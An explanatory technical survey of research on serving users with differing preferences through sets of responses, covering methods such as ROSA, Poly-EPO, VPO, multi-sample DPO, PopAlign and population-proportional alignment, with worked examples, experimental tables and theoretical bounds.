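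A ranking of sets also doesn't determine the probabilities of the states, because making a state twice as likely relative to the others and halving all its scores leaves every comparison unchanged. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) obtained an essentially unique set of possible future preferences by using rankings of menus of lotteries, a richer collection of options. They also allowed for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might prefer one without cake.

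A developer would usually use the formula in the other direction, working out which set is best from the types of user, how common each type is and how each type scores the responses.

### The best response may not belong in the best pair

Suppose two equally common types of user score three responses, p, q and r, as follows. Each user picks their favourite from whatever the app displays.

| Responses shown | First user gets | Second user gets | Average |
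|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| {q} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {r} | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| {p, q} | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| {q, r} | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| {p, r} | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The best single response is q, but the best pair is {p, r}. This violates responsiveness, because replacing r in {p, r} with the better response q makes the pair worse. It also violates independence, because {q} is better than {r}, but adding p to both makes {p, q} worse than {p, r}. Neither violation looks like a mistake, because q's average score measures how well it does alone, while its value in a pair depends on which users the other response already satisfies.

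Pooled judgements of single responses cannot identify the best pair to offer. The first user ranks the responses p, q, r and the second ranks them r, q, p, so every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in the pooled data, and a Bradley-Terry model would give all three responses the same score. The pair that gives both users their favourite is {p, r}. If half of users instead ranked the responses q, p, r and the other half r, p, q, the pooled data would be identical, but the pair that gives everybody their favourite would be {q, r}. More comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two populations, but a record of which judgements came from the same person would. The averages in the table also assume that the two users' scores are on a common scale.

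Additional responses bring diminishing returns. A new response helps a user only by as much as it improves on the best one already on the list, and that best one never gets worse as the list grows. Adding q to {p} raises the average by 3, while adding q to {p, r} does not change it. Choosing responses one at a time can still miss the best list. A developer who starts with the best single response, q, and then adds the most helpful second one gets an average of 8 instead of 10.

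### Drawing the responses independently

An app that builds its list by sampling the same model twice cannot guarantee one p and one r. If the model gives each half the time, only half of the lists contain both, and the average is 7.5. A model that gives p and r 40% of the time each and q the other 20% does slightly better, averaging 7.6. Here q is useful again because it makes drawing p twice or r twice less likely. With three draws, repeats matter less, and q's ideal share falls to about 10%.

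GX-Chen and colleagues based a training method called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions) on this kind of calculation. It draws n responses from the model and a reward function from a specified distribution, then scores the group by the highest reward any response receives under that function. This applies Kreps's formula to the model's own samples. In one version of the training update, only the best response under each reward function receives credit, equal to its reward minus the second-highest reward.

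Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, each of which gives 1 to a different response and 0 to everything else. If the user chooses from n independent draws, where n is at least two, the only optimal model gives each of the m responses probability 1/m. A user whose preferred response has probability π doesn't get it in any of the draws with probability (1 − π)^n, and the average of these probabilities is lowest when the m responses are equally likely. With one draw, any mixture of the m responses does equally well.

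Adding a general bonus for randomness keeps every response possible, including bad ones, and can rank a more random model above one with a higher reward. ROSA avoids these problems but must be given the distribution of reward functions, which a single reward model fitted to pooled judgements does not contain.

### Asymptotic Universal Alignment

In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) ask how well one model can serve users who disagree if it offers each of them k responses. They measure this by win rates instead of scores. A k-response model wins against a rival's single response if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of the k responses at least as much as the rival's. The model is (k, f(k))-robustly aligned if, for every prompt, it wins with probability at least f(k) against every possible single-response rival. A family of models achieves asymptotic universal alignment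 if f(k) approaches 1 as k grows.

Their main theorem is that the best rate anyone can guarantee in general with k responses is k/(k+1), and that k independent draws from a suitable model achieve it. That is 50% with one response, 67% with two, 80% with four and 90% with nine. The model may have to be different for each k.

The proof uses a game with k+1 players. Each player chooses an output distribution and draws one response from it. A player's payoff is the probability that a random user strictly prefers that player's response to all the others.

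1. The game treats all players alike, and standard results guarantee an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same distribution.
2. In that equilibrium, each player wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time, because the k+1 draws are interchangeable and at most one of them can win.
3. No player can gain by switching, so no rival can win more than 1/(k+1) of the time against k draws from the equilibrium distribution.
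4. The k draws therefore win at least k/(k+1) of the time.

No method can do better in general, because every ordering of a very long list of responses could be equally common among users. A rival's response that is not among the k displayed would then be the user's favourite of the k+1 with probability 1/(k+1).

Nash learning is the special case with k = 1, and drawing more responses from its solution may add almost nothing. Suppose 51% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B. The Nash solution always gives A, so the user sees k copies of A, and a rival that always gives B still wins 49% of the time. With two draws, a model that gives A and B equally often would lose at most about 13% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that populations exist in which Nash learning's guarantee stays as close to 50% as we like, for every k. Ordinary RLHF can collapse onto the majority's choice in the same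 way. The guarantee from sampling uniformly from all possible responses does approach 100%, but only when k is comparable to the number of possible responses, which is far too large for text.

"Universal" is a strong word for this guarantee. With four responses, it can hold even if a group of less than a fifth of users dislikes all of them. A win also means only that the user likes one of the responses at least as much as the rival's, which may itself be poor.

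A model built to offer k responses has a lower guaranteed win rate if the user sees fewer. If it is sampled ℓ times, the guarantee is min(k, ℓ)/(k+1), so a model built for four responses guarantees only 20% when the app displays one, while a Nash model guarantees 50%. If the rival also offers several responses, drawing m of them independently from one distribution, the best possible guarantee is k/(k+m), which is about 67% for four responses against two. If the rival can coordinate its two responses, Cai and Zheng can guarantee only 60% with four, and they do not know whether a better guarantee is possible.

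Pairwise win rates are not enough to find these models. In the first p, q, r population, every user likes something in {p, r} at least as much as q. In the second, half of users prefer q to both p and r, although every pairwise win rate is the same as in the first. Training requires data on how often users prefer one response to all of several others. It also requires a convention for duplicates. If a user's opinion of A is fixed and A and B are equally popular, showing A twice is no better than showing it once, and {A, A} beats {B} half the time. If each copy gets a fresh, noisy evaluation, {A, A} beats {B} two-thirds of the time. Both assumptions are consistent with the same comparisons of A with B.

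Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models. They assume that the user, or an automatic selector, reliably finds the best of the k responses, and they acknowledge that people may not want to read a long list.

### Set reinforcement learning and Poly-EPO

Set reinforcement learning trains a model on a score for a whole group of responses. The score can be almost anything, provided that its average cannot be rewritten as the average of fixed scores for single responses. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, give a practical way to turn a group score into credit for each response:

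1. Sample N responses to a prompt.
2. Form groups of n from them, either all possible groups or a random selection.
3. Score each group and subtract the average score of all the groups.
4. Give each response the average result of the groups that contain it.

Standard training methods can then use this credit in place of the usual one. Under pass@n, for example, a correct response gets credit equal to the chance that n independent attempts would all fail. If half of attempts succeed and n is 8, that chance is only 0.4%, so there is little to learn from. An incorrect response never gets positive credit, however original it is.

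Poly-EPO uses a different score, the average reward of the group multiplied by its diversity. A second language model sorts the responses by reasoning strategy, and diversity is the number of different strategies in the group divided by n. Suppose three of four responses are correct and use the same strategy, and the fourth is wrong but uses a new one. With groups of three, the all-correct group scores 1 × 1/3, or about 0.33, and each of the other three groups scores 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. The wrong response gets a credit of about +0.03 and each correct one about −0.01. Orney and colleagues see an advantage in crediting promising failures, since a new strategy may need practice before it works. The wrong response does no harm to a user with a reliable checker, but the best-member rule would not reward it, because the user already has a correct answer.

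They trained Qwen-3-4B-Base, a small language model, on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. One comparison model used GRPO, a standard method that judges each response against the others to the same prompt. Another used GRPO with a diversity bonus for each response, based on the same sorting by strategy. On six sets of unseen problems, Poly-EPO improved pass@k by up to 20%. With as few as 32 attempts, the original model began to overtake both GRPO-trained models, which suggests that GRPO training had narrowed the model's range of approaches.

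During training, the number of strategies among the correct responses rose under Poly-EPO, stayed flat with the bonus and fell under plain GRPO. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k results, because Poly-EPO had trained against the same model that counted the strategies. The method needs this judge as well as a reward, and someone has to decide what counts as a different strategy, since that can't be worked out from judgements that one solution is better than another, however many there are.

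*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) uses the same credit scheme without a diversity measure. The model reads a group of its own attempts and writes final answers based on them, and the group's score is the average reward of those answers. This is closer to combining the responses than to picking one, since two flawed attempts might each contribute a useful step. A model trained with SPIRAL scored up to 15% higher than one trained with GRPO using the same amount of compute, when both combined several attempts at test time.

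### Writing several answers together

In the p, q, r example, independent draws could reach at most 7.6. A model that writes both responses in one output can reach 10, because it can take the first into account when it writes the second. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to do this with multi-answer reinforcement learning. The model reasons once, lists K distinct answers, and gets a reward for each correct one. If only one answer is correct, this amounts to training for pass@K.

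In a test on medical diagnosis, models listed three possible conditions for each patient. Their lists contained 0.79 correct conditions on average, compared with 0.62 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. But the first condition listed was correct only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the single-answer model. On programming tasks, first-answer accuracy instead rose from 29% to 49%, and the model used less than half as much text. Calculating the reward requires a list of all the acceptable answers, or at least a way to check each one.

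*Vector Policy Optimization* (VPO; Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) adds uncertainty about the reward. It applies when a response has several scores, such as one for each test that a program should pass. VPO draws random weights for these scores, finds the best response in the list under each set of weights, and averages the results. The score for the list is again the expected value of its best member.

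They prove that an optimal list includes every response that is the best choice for some range of weights (a "supported" response), if the list has room for them all. If it doesn't, no optimal list has duplicates, and at least one contains only supported responses.

If we treat the two users' scores as scores on two qualities, p is (10, 0), q is (6, 6) and r is (0, 10). The best choice is q when the weight on the first quality is between 0.4 and 0.6, so q is supported. If that weight is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the pair {p, r} has an expected value of 7.5, and adding q raises it to 7.6. With only the two original users, adding q was worth nothing. If q were (4, 4), it would not be supported, because p or r would score at least 5 under any weights. A user who needs some of both qualities might still want it, and Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums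 may miss such preferences.

The VPO experiments used small Qwen models and lists of three answers on four tasks. The table gives the average score of the best of 30 candidates, measured with the same fixed weights that GRPO trained on. "Best-of-k" trains for the best of several separate responses, and "Multi-answer" trains for lists of answers, both under those weights.

| Task | GRPO | Best-of-k | Multi-answer | VPO |
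|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding routes through mazes | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.436 | 0.593 |
| Questions that combine several passages | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| Identifying people and things from chains of clues | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| Calling software tools | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on every task, even though GRPO had trained on the same weights used in the test. VPO's lead over best-of-k training was much smaller, and with only three candidates best-of-k training was ahead on three of the four tasks. On the mazes, the untrained model scored 0.714 with 30 candidates, higher than any trained model. Training had improved single attempts but lost some routes that a long search would have found.

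VPO produces three answers per output, so it gets more feedback than GRPO during training. To check whether this explained VPO's advantage, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues gave GRPO three times as many outputs on the questions that combine several passages. GRPO's best-of-three score rose from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779. In a programming test with 279 problems, GRPO was better with one attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew.

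VPO depends on separate scores that disagree. When Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used five scores from an existing reward model for general chatbot responses, the scores nearly always rose and fell together, and VPO did no better than methods with a single reward. If a developer has only pooled verdicts about which response is better overall, there is only one score, and VPO reduces to ordinary best-of-k training.

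## Groups of responses valued for their variety

A user who picks one response from a list benefits from variety only when it is uncertain which one they will want. Sometimes people use all the responses and judge the group as a whole. For example, a parent might play every game on a list with their child, or a company might fill a web page with generated portraits. The groups compared below are all the same size, and a group can contain the same response more than once.

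### What responsiveness settles

Responsiveness requires that replacing one member of a group with a better response improves the group. So {a, c} is better than {b, c}, because a is better than b. Responsiveness does not rank {a, d} against {b, c}, because replacing b with a improves the group but replacing c with d makes it worse.

Six games form 15 pairs, giving 105 comparisons between pairs. Responsiveness and transitivity together settle 90 of them. In the remaining 15, both games in one pair rank between the two games in the other pair. Stochastic dominance settles the same 90 comparisons when an app picks one game from each pair with equal probability, although here the parent plays both games.

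Economists use responsiveness to study colleges that admit a fixed number of students. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik report that if we add neutrality, the condition that only the pattern of ranks matters, just two complete and transitive rankings of pairs remain when there are five or more items. One compares the best members first, so {a, f} beats {b, c}, and the other compares the worst members first, so {b, c} beats {a, f}.

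Additive scores allow a compromise. With the illustrative scores, {a, d} ranks above {b, c} (13 to 11), but {b, e} ranks below {c, d} (7 to 8). In both comparisons, the first group contains the best and worst of the four responses and the second contains the middle two. The different results are reasonable if the scores measure real differences in worth. For groups of equal size, totals and averages give the same ranking, and adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

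Any additive ranking is responsive, so it cannot represent complementarity, where the value of a response depends on what accompanies it. If a and b are both running games and c is a quiet one, a parent may prefer a and c to a and b, even though b is better than c on its own. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik give an example in which every added item improves a set and z is better than y, which is better than x, but the pairs rank {x, y} > {x, z} > {y, z}. This is the reverse of the order that responsiveness requires.

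A ranking can also fail to be additive in a way that is harder to spot. In another of their examples, adding the same items to two sets never changes their order, but the ranking includes these four comparisons:

- {w, x, z} > {v, y}
- {v, z} > {w, x}
- {x, y} > {w, z}
- {w} > {x, z}

Each item appears equally often on the left and on the right, so the two sides have the same total whatever the scores are, and no scores can make all four left-hand sets better.

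### When every response is equally good

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a model asked for a random digit. Nobody prefers 3 to 5, but most people would rather see ten varied answers than ten 3s. Similarly, a picture of a female software engineer is no better or worse than one of a male software engineer, but people may object if every picture shows a man.

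Responsiveness doesn't determine which group is better here, because no digit is better than another. Under its natural extension to ties, swapping a response for an equally good one leaves the group equally good. Nine such swaps turn ten 3s into the digits 0 to 9, so the two groups must tie and we can't prefer the varied one.

No rule that looks only at the ranking of individual items can always rank groups correctly. Suppose one user wants ten random digits and another wants a digit to print on all ten shirts of a team. All ten digits tie in both cases, so any such rule must treat the two users alike. But the first user prefers a varied group and the second prefers ten copies of the same digit. The first user's preference also violates the group version of Negative Dominance, since no digit in the varied group is better than the repeated digit.

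A rule could favour groups with more distinct responses. That would suit the first user, but someone would have chosen the rule for that purpose, and it would not work for pictures. Li, Singh and Grover (2024) point out in *PopAlign* that pictures of white male doctors can vary in hairstyle, camera angle and background. A count of distinct responses would give these pictures the highest score because each image is different, so someone has to specify which differences matter.

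### Multi-sample DPO and IPO

Wang and colleagues extend DPO and IPO to compare a winning group with a losing group for the same prompt. They give each group a score and apply the Bradley-Terry model to these scores. As in DPO, they then replace each score with the log of a ratio, here the probability that the trained model produces the whole group divided by the probability that the starting model does.

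The model draws its responses independently, so the probability of a group is the product of the probabilities of its members. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and Wang and colleagues divide by the number of responses so that larger groups don't count for more. Let W be the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the winning group, and L the same average over the losing group. The loss for multi-sample DPO (mDPO) is

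log(1 + e^(−λ(W − L))),

where λ is the weight of the KL penalty (1/β in the earlier formula for the training objective). The loss falls as W rises above L. Multi-sample IPO (mIPO) uses (W − L − t)² instead, where t is a fixed target for the gap.

Training usually uses only k responses from each group, which creates a bias in mIPO. Suppose the true gap is exactly t, so the loss should be zero. If the log-ratios in each group have a variance of 1 and k is 5, the estimated gap will differ from t by chance, with an average squared error of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. Wang and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting each group's sample variance divided by k, which works because the square can be expanded. They have no such correction for mDPO, but its bias shrinks as k grows.

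The correction may matter for more than accuracy. Ordinary IPO, applied to randomly matched pairs from the same groups, has an uncorrected error with k = 1, so it penalises the full spread of log-ratios within each group. But a model needs some spread to even out its digits, because it has to raise the probabilities of rare digits more than those of common ones.

### Numbers, portraits and stories

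To test random number generation, Wang and colleagues built about 3,000 pairs of groups from prompts asking for an integer in a short range. Winning groups came from an even distribution and losing groups from uneven ones. They trained Llama 3-8B, a small language model that had strongly favoured the number 7, and tested it on 100 new prompts. The mIPO model had a more even output distribution than the IPO model on 95% of prompts, and mDPO beat DPO on 80%. All four beat ordinary fine-tuning on at least 98%. Without an added loss term that rewards high probability on the training answers, the model tended to give numbers outside the range. The basic loss only compares the two groups, so it does not stop probability from moving to answers in neither group.

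The portrait experiment used 50 occupations, 80% for training and the rest for testing. Each winning group had six images, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The losing images came from the original model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the chance that two randomly chosen portraits of the same occupation differ in gender or race. An even mix would score 0.5 for gender and about 0.67 for race.

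| Model | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Fine-tuned on the winning images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

Fine-tuning on the winning images, without comparing groups, produced about 85% of mDPO's improvement, so most of the benefit came from training on balanced images.

The story experiment used more than 8,000 prompts. For each one, Llama 3-8B wrote five winning stories, instructed to use fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. An older model, Llama 2-7B, wrote five losing stories with no instructions about genre. Below, the distance from an even mix of genres is a KL divergence, so lower is better. GPT-4o graded quality with 14 yes-or-no questions.

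| Method | Distance from an even mix | Quality (out of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.170 | 10.57 |
| mDPO, k = 3 | 0.126 | 10.67 |
| mDPO, k = 5 | 0.142 | 11.48 |
| IPO | 0.125 | 10.62 |
| mIPO, k = 3 | 0.094 | 11.19 |
| mIPO, k = 5 | 0.050 | 10.81 |

The multi-sample methods did better on both measures, although larger groups did not always help. The winning and losing stories differed in which model wrote them as well as in genre mix, so the quality scores may partly reflect the stronger model's writing.

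### Averaging out unreliable labels

Comparing groups of answers can help even when variety isn't a goal. Wang and colleagues had Llama 3-70B and the smaller Llama 3-8B answer the same prompts five times each, and labelled the larger model's answers as winners without checking them. Some of those labels must be wrong when answers are compared one to one, but comparing averages is more reliable. Suppose one answer from the larger model beats one from the smaller model 60% of the time. If quality scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the larger model's total score over five answers is higher about 71% of the time.

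Win rates generally rose with k in this experiment. But when GPT-4o judged the groups directly, to simulate error-free labels, multi-sample training had no real advantage over single-sample training. That test concerned general quality, where one answer can be better than another, so groups may still be needed for variety.

### What the averaged loss can learn

Suppose the group {1, 5, 8} is preferred to {3, 3, 3}. Multi-sample DPO raises the probabilities of 1, 5 and 8 and lowers the probability of 3, as it would if an annotator had said that 1, 5 and 8 were each better than 3. The loss contains no term for repetition, so the only new information is which groups someone labelled as winners.

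A person who likes variety will also prefer {3, 5, 8} to {1, 1, 1}, {1, 3, 8} to {5, 5, 5}, and {1, 3, 5} to {8, 8, 8}. Across the four comparisons, each digit appears three times among the winners and three times among the losers. As in the earlier example with v, w, x, y and z, no scores for single digits can rank all four winners above the groups they beat. If the four comparisons were equally common in the training data and the loss had no extra term, mDPO would leave the starting model unchanged. A model that gave 3 half the time would still do so, even though the person chose the more varied group every time.

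The method works when the losing groups contain too much of whatever the model overproduces. In the portrait experiment they came from the original model, so training made the kinds of portrait it overproduced less common. But nothing in the loss stops this once the mix is even. Suppose large losing groups contain 3 half the time and 1, 5 and 8 a sixth of the time each, while winning groups contain each digit a quarter of the time. Making 3 rarer always increases W − L, even after its share has fallen below a quarter. mIPO sets a target for the gap, but that target need not correspond to an even mix. The near-even results for random numbers are probably due partly to the extra term, which favours the mix in the winning groups, and partly to the limited amount of training. In the ocean experiment, by contrast, the reward for an answer turned negative as soon as its share passed the target.

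When images are sampled independently, even a perfectly balanced portrait model would produce one of each of the six combinations in only about 1.5% of groups of six. Repeats are fine for random digits, since ten truly random digits include only six or seven different ones on average. But a company that wants one portrait of each kind on its page has the same problem as the app that needed both p and r. The company also can't reliably get pages that each show six portraits of one person, with a different person on each page, because independent draws are certain to match only if the model always gives the same person, and then every page would show that person. A model can meet either request if it produces the six portraits together.

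### Images trained one at a time

PopAlign, which Li and colleagues developed independently, makes the role of the labels even clearer. It also begins with a Bradley-Terry comparison between sets of images, but its final training objective drops the comparison and simply makes each image from a winning set more likely and each image from a losing set less likely.

Li and colleagues could not get balanced sets just by sampling the image model SDXL. Only 6 of 100 pictures of a "doctor" showed women, and none of 100 pictures of an "engineer" did. So they created the winning sets by adding words such as "female" or "Asian" to the prompts and used a classifier to remove images that didn't match.

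After training, the model's distance from an even gender mix fell from 0.417 to 0.184, and its distance from an even racial mix fell from 0.666 to 0.258. Image quality stayed similar. When a prompt named a gender and race, the trained model still followed it 98% of the time. A version of SDXL trained on ordinary preferences between single images produced better images than the original, but its racial distance was almost the same, at 0.642.

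### Scoring the set as a whole

A group objective does not necessarily reward variety. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) note in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that if a set's score is the average of its members' rewards, training on it is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the group only to put individual rewards on a common scale, as Liu, He and Li (2026) explain in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*.

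Hamid and colleagues instead score a group by multiplying its average reward by its diversity, as Poly-EPO later did. If every digit earns a reward of 1 and diversity is the share of distinct answers, {1, 5, 8} scores 1 and {3, 3, 3} scores 1/3. This score gets all four of the earlier comparisons right, which no sum of fixed scores can do. They still sample responses independently, so a model that gives each of the ten digits equally often averages about 0.90 for groups of three.

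Other methods put the diversity measure into the reward for each response. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes one called DARLING, which multiplies a response's quality by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning, according to a trained classifier. So each answer in {3, 3, 3} gets zero, while each in {1, 5, 8} gets full credit. *SetPO* (2026) adds a bonus, with an adjustable weight, for each response's contribution to its group's diversity. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps ordinary pairwise training but chooses the most unusual of the top-scoring responses as the winner.

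Many of these methods work poorly once a model has collapsed onto one answer. If all the sampled responses are the same, they get the same reward, so GRPO cannot favour one over another. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) deliberately switches off its diversity reward when the responses are too similar.

### Learned bundle rewards

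A developer can train a model to score whole sets instead of choosing a formula for diversity. Aouali, Vasile and colleagues (2026) do this in *RecoAtlas*, a test and training environment for shopping assistants. Someone who wants to take up the guitar needs a guitar, a tuner, picks and a strap, so several good guitars would be a poor answer. A learned bundle reward can represent this complementarity because it scores all the products together against the request.

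As examples of good sets, Aouali and colleagues collected groups of three to seven products that the same person had bought or reviewed favourably within a week. GPT-5.6 checked that the products in each group plausibly served one goal, then wrote a matching request. The reward model learned to score these examples above altered sets and sets paired with the wrong request. It may have been able to identify some of the bad examples from a single irrelevant product, so success at this task doesn't prove that it learned how products work together. Its score can also depend on the order of the products, which should not matter for a set.

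They then trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to assemble sets for about 2,000 requests. The training reward was either the learned reward or the share of the original products that the model recovered exactly. The table shows the percentage of products recovered on 1,960 new requests in each domain.

| Training reward | H&M clothing | Musical instruments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 6.07 |
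| Exact recovery | 1.30 | 10.40 |
| Learned bundle reward | 1.95 | 9.00 |

The learned reward did worse than the exact-recovery reward on musical instruments but better on clothing, where exact matches are too rare to give much guidance. Even the clothing result is weak evidence for the learned reward, because a model trained on musical instruments with the exact-recovery reward also scored 1.95% on clothing, despite no training on clothing requests. A suitable product gets no credit unless it was in the original set, so the low percentages do not mean that nearly all the suggestions were bad.

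### Who labelled the groups

None of these projects trained on people's direct judgements of which of two groups was better. Wang and colleagues decided in advance which groups would win. Li and colleagues relied on edited prompts and a classifier, though they asked people to compare small sets of images after training. Purchases come closer to human judgement, but two products bought in the same week may be unrelated, and H&M's data do not record which items belonged to the same order.

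Language models often stand in for human judges. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses GPT-4o to judge which of two sets of ten responses is more diverse. An experiment by Aouali and colleagues gives some reason for caution about this substitution. When they gave a shopping assistant search tools trained on customer behaviour, it recovered 11.6% of the original purchases instead of 8.1%, but GPT-5.6's ratings of the products' relevance hardly changed (0.864 against 0.872). The ratings and the purchases evidently measure different things, and neither directly measures whether people prefer the set.

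Li and colleagues suggest a way to collect human judgements of sets without asking anyone to design a perfect one. A person starts with a set of images, sees one image replaced at random, and accepts the change if it makes the set fairer. If the set showed mostly men, the person would accept replacing a man with a woman, reject the reverse, and stop once the set was balanced. Whether a replacement improves the set depends on the other images in it, which responsiveness rules out. Li and colleagues did not try the procedure because qualified annotators would have cost too much.

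## Matching the mix of opinion in a population

In the last section, the researchers chose to split the portraits evenly between men and women. A developer could instead base the mix on people's opinions. If 60% of people think one answer is best and 40% favour another, the model would give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. To do this, the developer has to know the shares, which pairwise judgements pooled from many people often don't reveal.

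### What pooled votes hide

Suppose half of a population ranks three responses x, y, z from best to worst, and the other half ranks them z, y, x. In a second population, half rank them y, x, z and half z, x, y. Every pairwise vote is tied in both populations, but the favourites are x and z in the first and y and z in the second. A model that gave each response as often as people rank it first would never give y to the first population or x to the second. More pairwise votes would not help distinguish the two populations, just as they would not help find the best pair of responses to display.

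Giving each response a third of the time is safest, because each favourite then gets two-thirds of its proper share. Any other mix gives some response less than a third of the time, and that response is a favourite in at least one of the populations, where it would get less than two-thirds of its proper share.

The problem arises even without ties. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares two populations. In the first, three equal groups rank the responses x, y, z; y, x, z; and z, x, y. In the second, two-thirds of people rank them x, y, z and one-third rank them z, y, x. In both populations, x beats y, x beats z and y beats z, each by two to one. But y is the favourite of a third of the first population and of nobody in the second. So no method that uses only these pairwise votes can exactly match the share of people who favour each response in every population.

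Fitting several reward models does not solve this by itself, because different sets of models can match the same votes. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small collection of reward models so that their combined votes match the data. For the tied votes above, one model favouring x and another favouring z would match perfectly, but so would a pair favouring y and z.

When there are only two responses, the vote does show what share of people prefers each one. But without a penalty, RLHF and Nash learning always give the majority's choice, whatever the size of the majority.

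### Population-proportional alignment

Kim and colleagues ask how close to the true shares a method can get. They treat everyone with the same favourite as a group and look for a method with four properties:

- Monotonicity: if someone moves a response up their ranking and changes nothing else, its probability does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks x above y, the model gives x at least as often as y.
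- Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. Exact matching means that α is 1.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences cannot push its favourite's probability above a limit. The limit rises with the group's size and reaches 100% only if the group is the whole population.

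Picking a person at random and giving their favourite response satisfies all four properties, but a developer who has only votes doesn't know people's favourites. RLHF and Nash learning violate the two new properties, proportional alignment and bounded manipulability.

Everyone whose favourite response is x will choose x in every comparison, so x's share of first choices cannot exceed its lowest vote share in any pairwise comparison. Kim and colleagues' method calculates this upper limit for each response and sets the probabilities in proportion to the limits. If the limits add up to U, every response gets a probability of at least 1/U times its true share of first choices. A developer can calculate U from the votes and so knows how strong the guarantee is.

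Suppose 30% of people rank the responses x, y, z, 45% rank them y, x, z and 25% rank them z, x, y.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Lowest vote share | 55% | 45% | 25% |
| Probability from the method | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| Probability if y's supporters misreport | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The method gives x too much probability because x is a popular second choice. In the last row, y's supporters falsely rank x last, which lowers x's worst vote share to 30%. The lie raises y's probability only to its proper share. Under RLHF with no penalty, the same lie would switch the model from always giving x to always giving y. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with share w can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2, which is 72.5% for this group.

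The guarantee can be weak. If all votes among M responses are tied, no method can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its true share, which is 20% for ten responses and almost nothing for open-ended text. Near-copies also distort the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, so the method gives A 60% of the time. If the developer adds a rewording of A that half of people prefer to the original, the upper limits become 50% for each version of A and 40% for B, and the two versions together get 71%.

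Proportionality also conflicts with majority rule. Any method that always chooses the response that beats every other in pairwise votes will give the minority's favourite no probability. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually moves probability towards the responses with the highest limits.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time and gave every film a probability at least 49% as large as its share of first choices. RLHF and Nash learning won 78% and 77% of the time, but each gave no probability to at least one film that someone had ranked first.

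They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One test used simulated people with favourite colours. In the others, GPT-4.1 supplied the judgements of groups that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles.

| Test | Method | Win rate over the original model | Lowest ratio of output share to population share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Proportional | 62% | 0.09 |
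| | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Expertise | Proportional | 76% | 0.14 |
| | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Style | Proportional | 84% | 0.50 |
| | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |

Even the proportional model produced one colour less than a tenth as often as it should have. On expertise, it barely differed from DPO, perhaps because GPT-4.1 also had to sort the responses by group and made mistakes.

### How far average satisfaction can fall

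People may not want their shares matched. In the first x, y, z population, matching gives everyone their favourite half the time and their least favourite the other half, while always giving y gives everyone their second choice. If each person values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0, the mix averages 0.5. Always giving y is then better if they value y at 0.8 and worse if they value it at 0.1. The votes could be tied in either case.

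Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average user satisfaction a developer can lose by seeing only comparisons between responses. They assume each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, with the gap in worth multiplied by a number η. A larger η means people more reliably choose the response they prefer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means users might get, on average, half the satisfaction they could have had.

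If each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is about 1.08 when η is 1 and 2.5 when η is 5. More reliable choices make the problem worse because they carry less information about strength of preference. People waver more when they care less, but someone who always picks the response they prefer gives the same answer whether they care a little or a lot.

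The proof uses a population in which a small minority has a strong preference. With η at 5, suppose that about 9% of people value response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.04. The minority chooses *a* more than 99% of the time, while the majority chooses against it only 55% of the time. These balance exactly, so every vote is tied and no method can identify *a*. Yet the average value of *a* across the population is about 0.092, roughly 2.5 times the average of 0.036 for each other response.

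The table gives the bounds for large η. The last column applies when the trained model must stay within a set KL divergence of the starting model.

| Method | No limit on divergence | Limited divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
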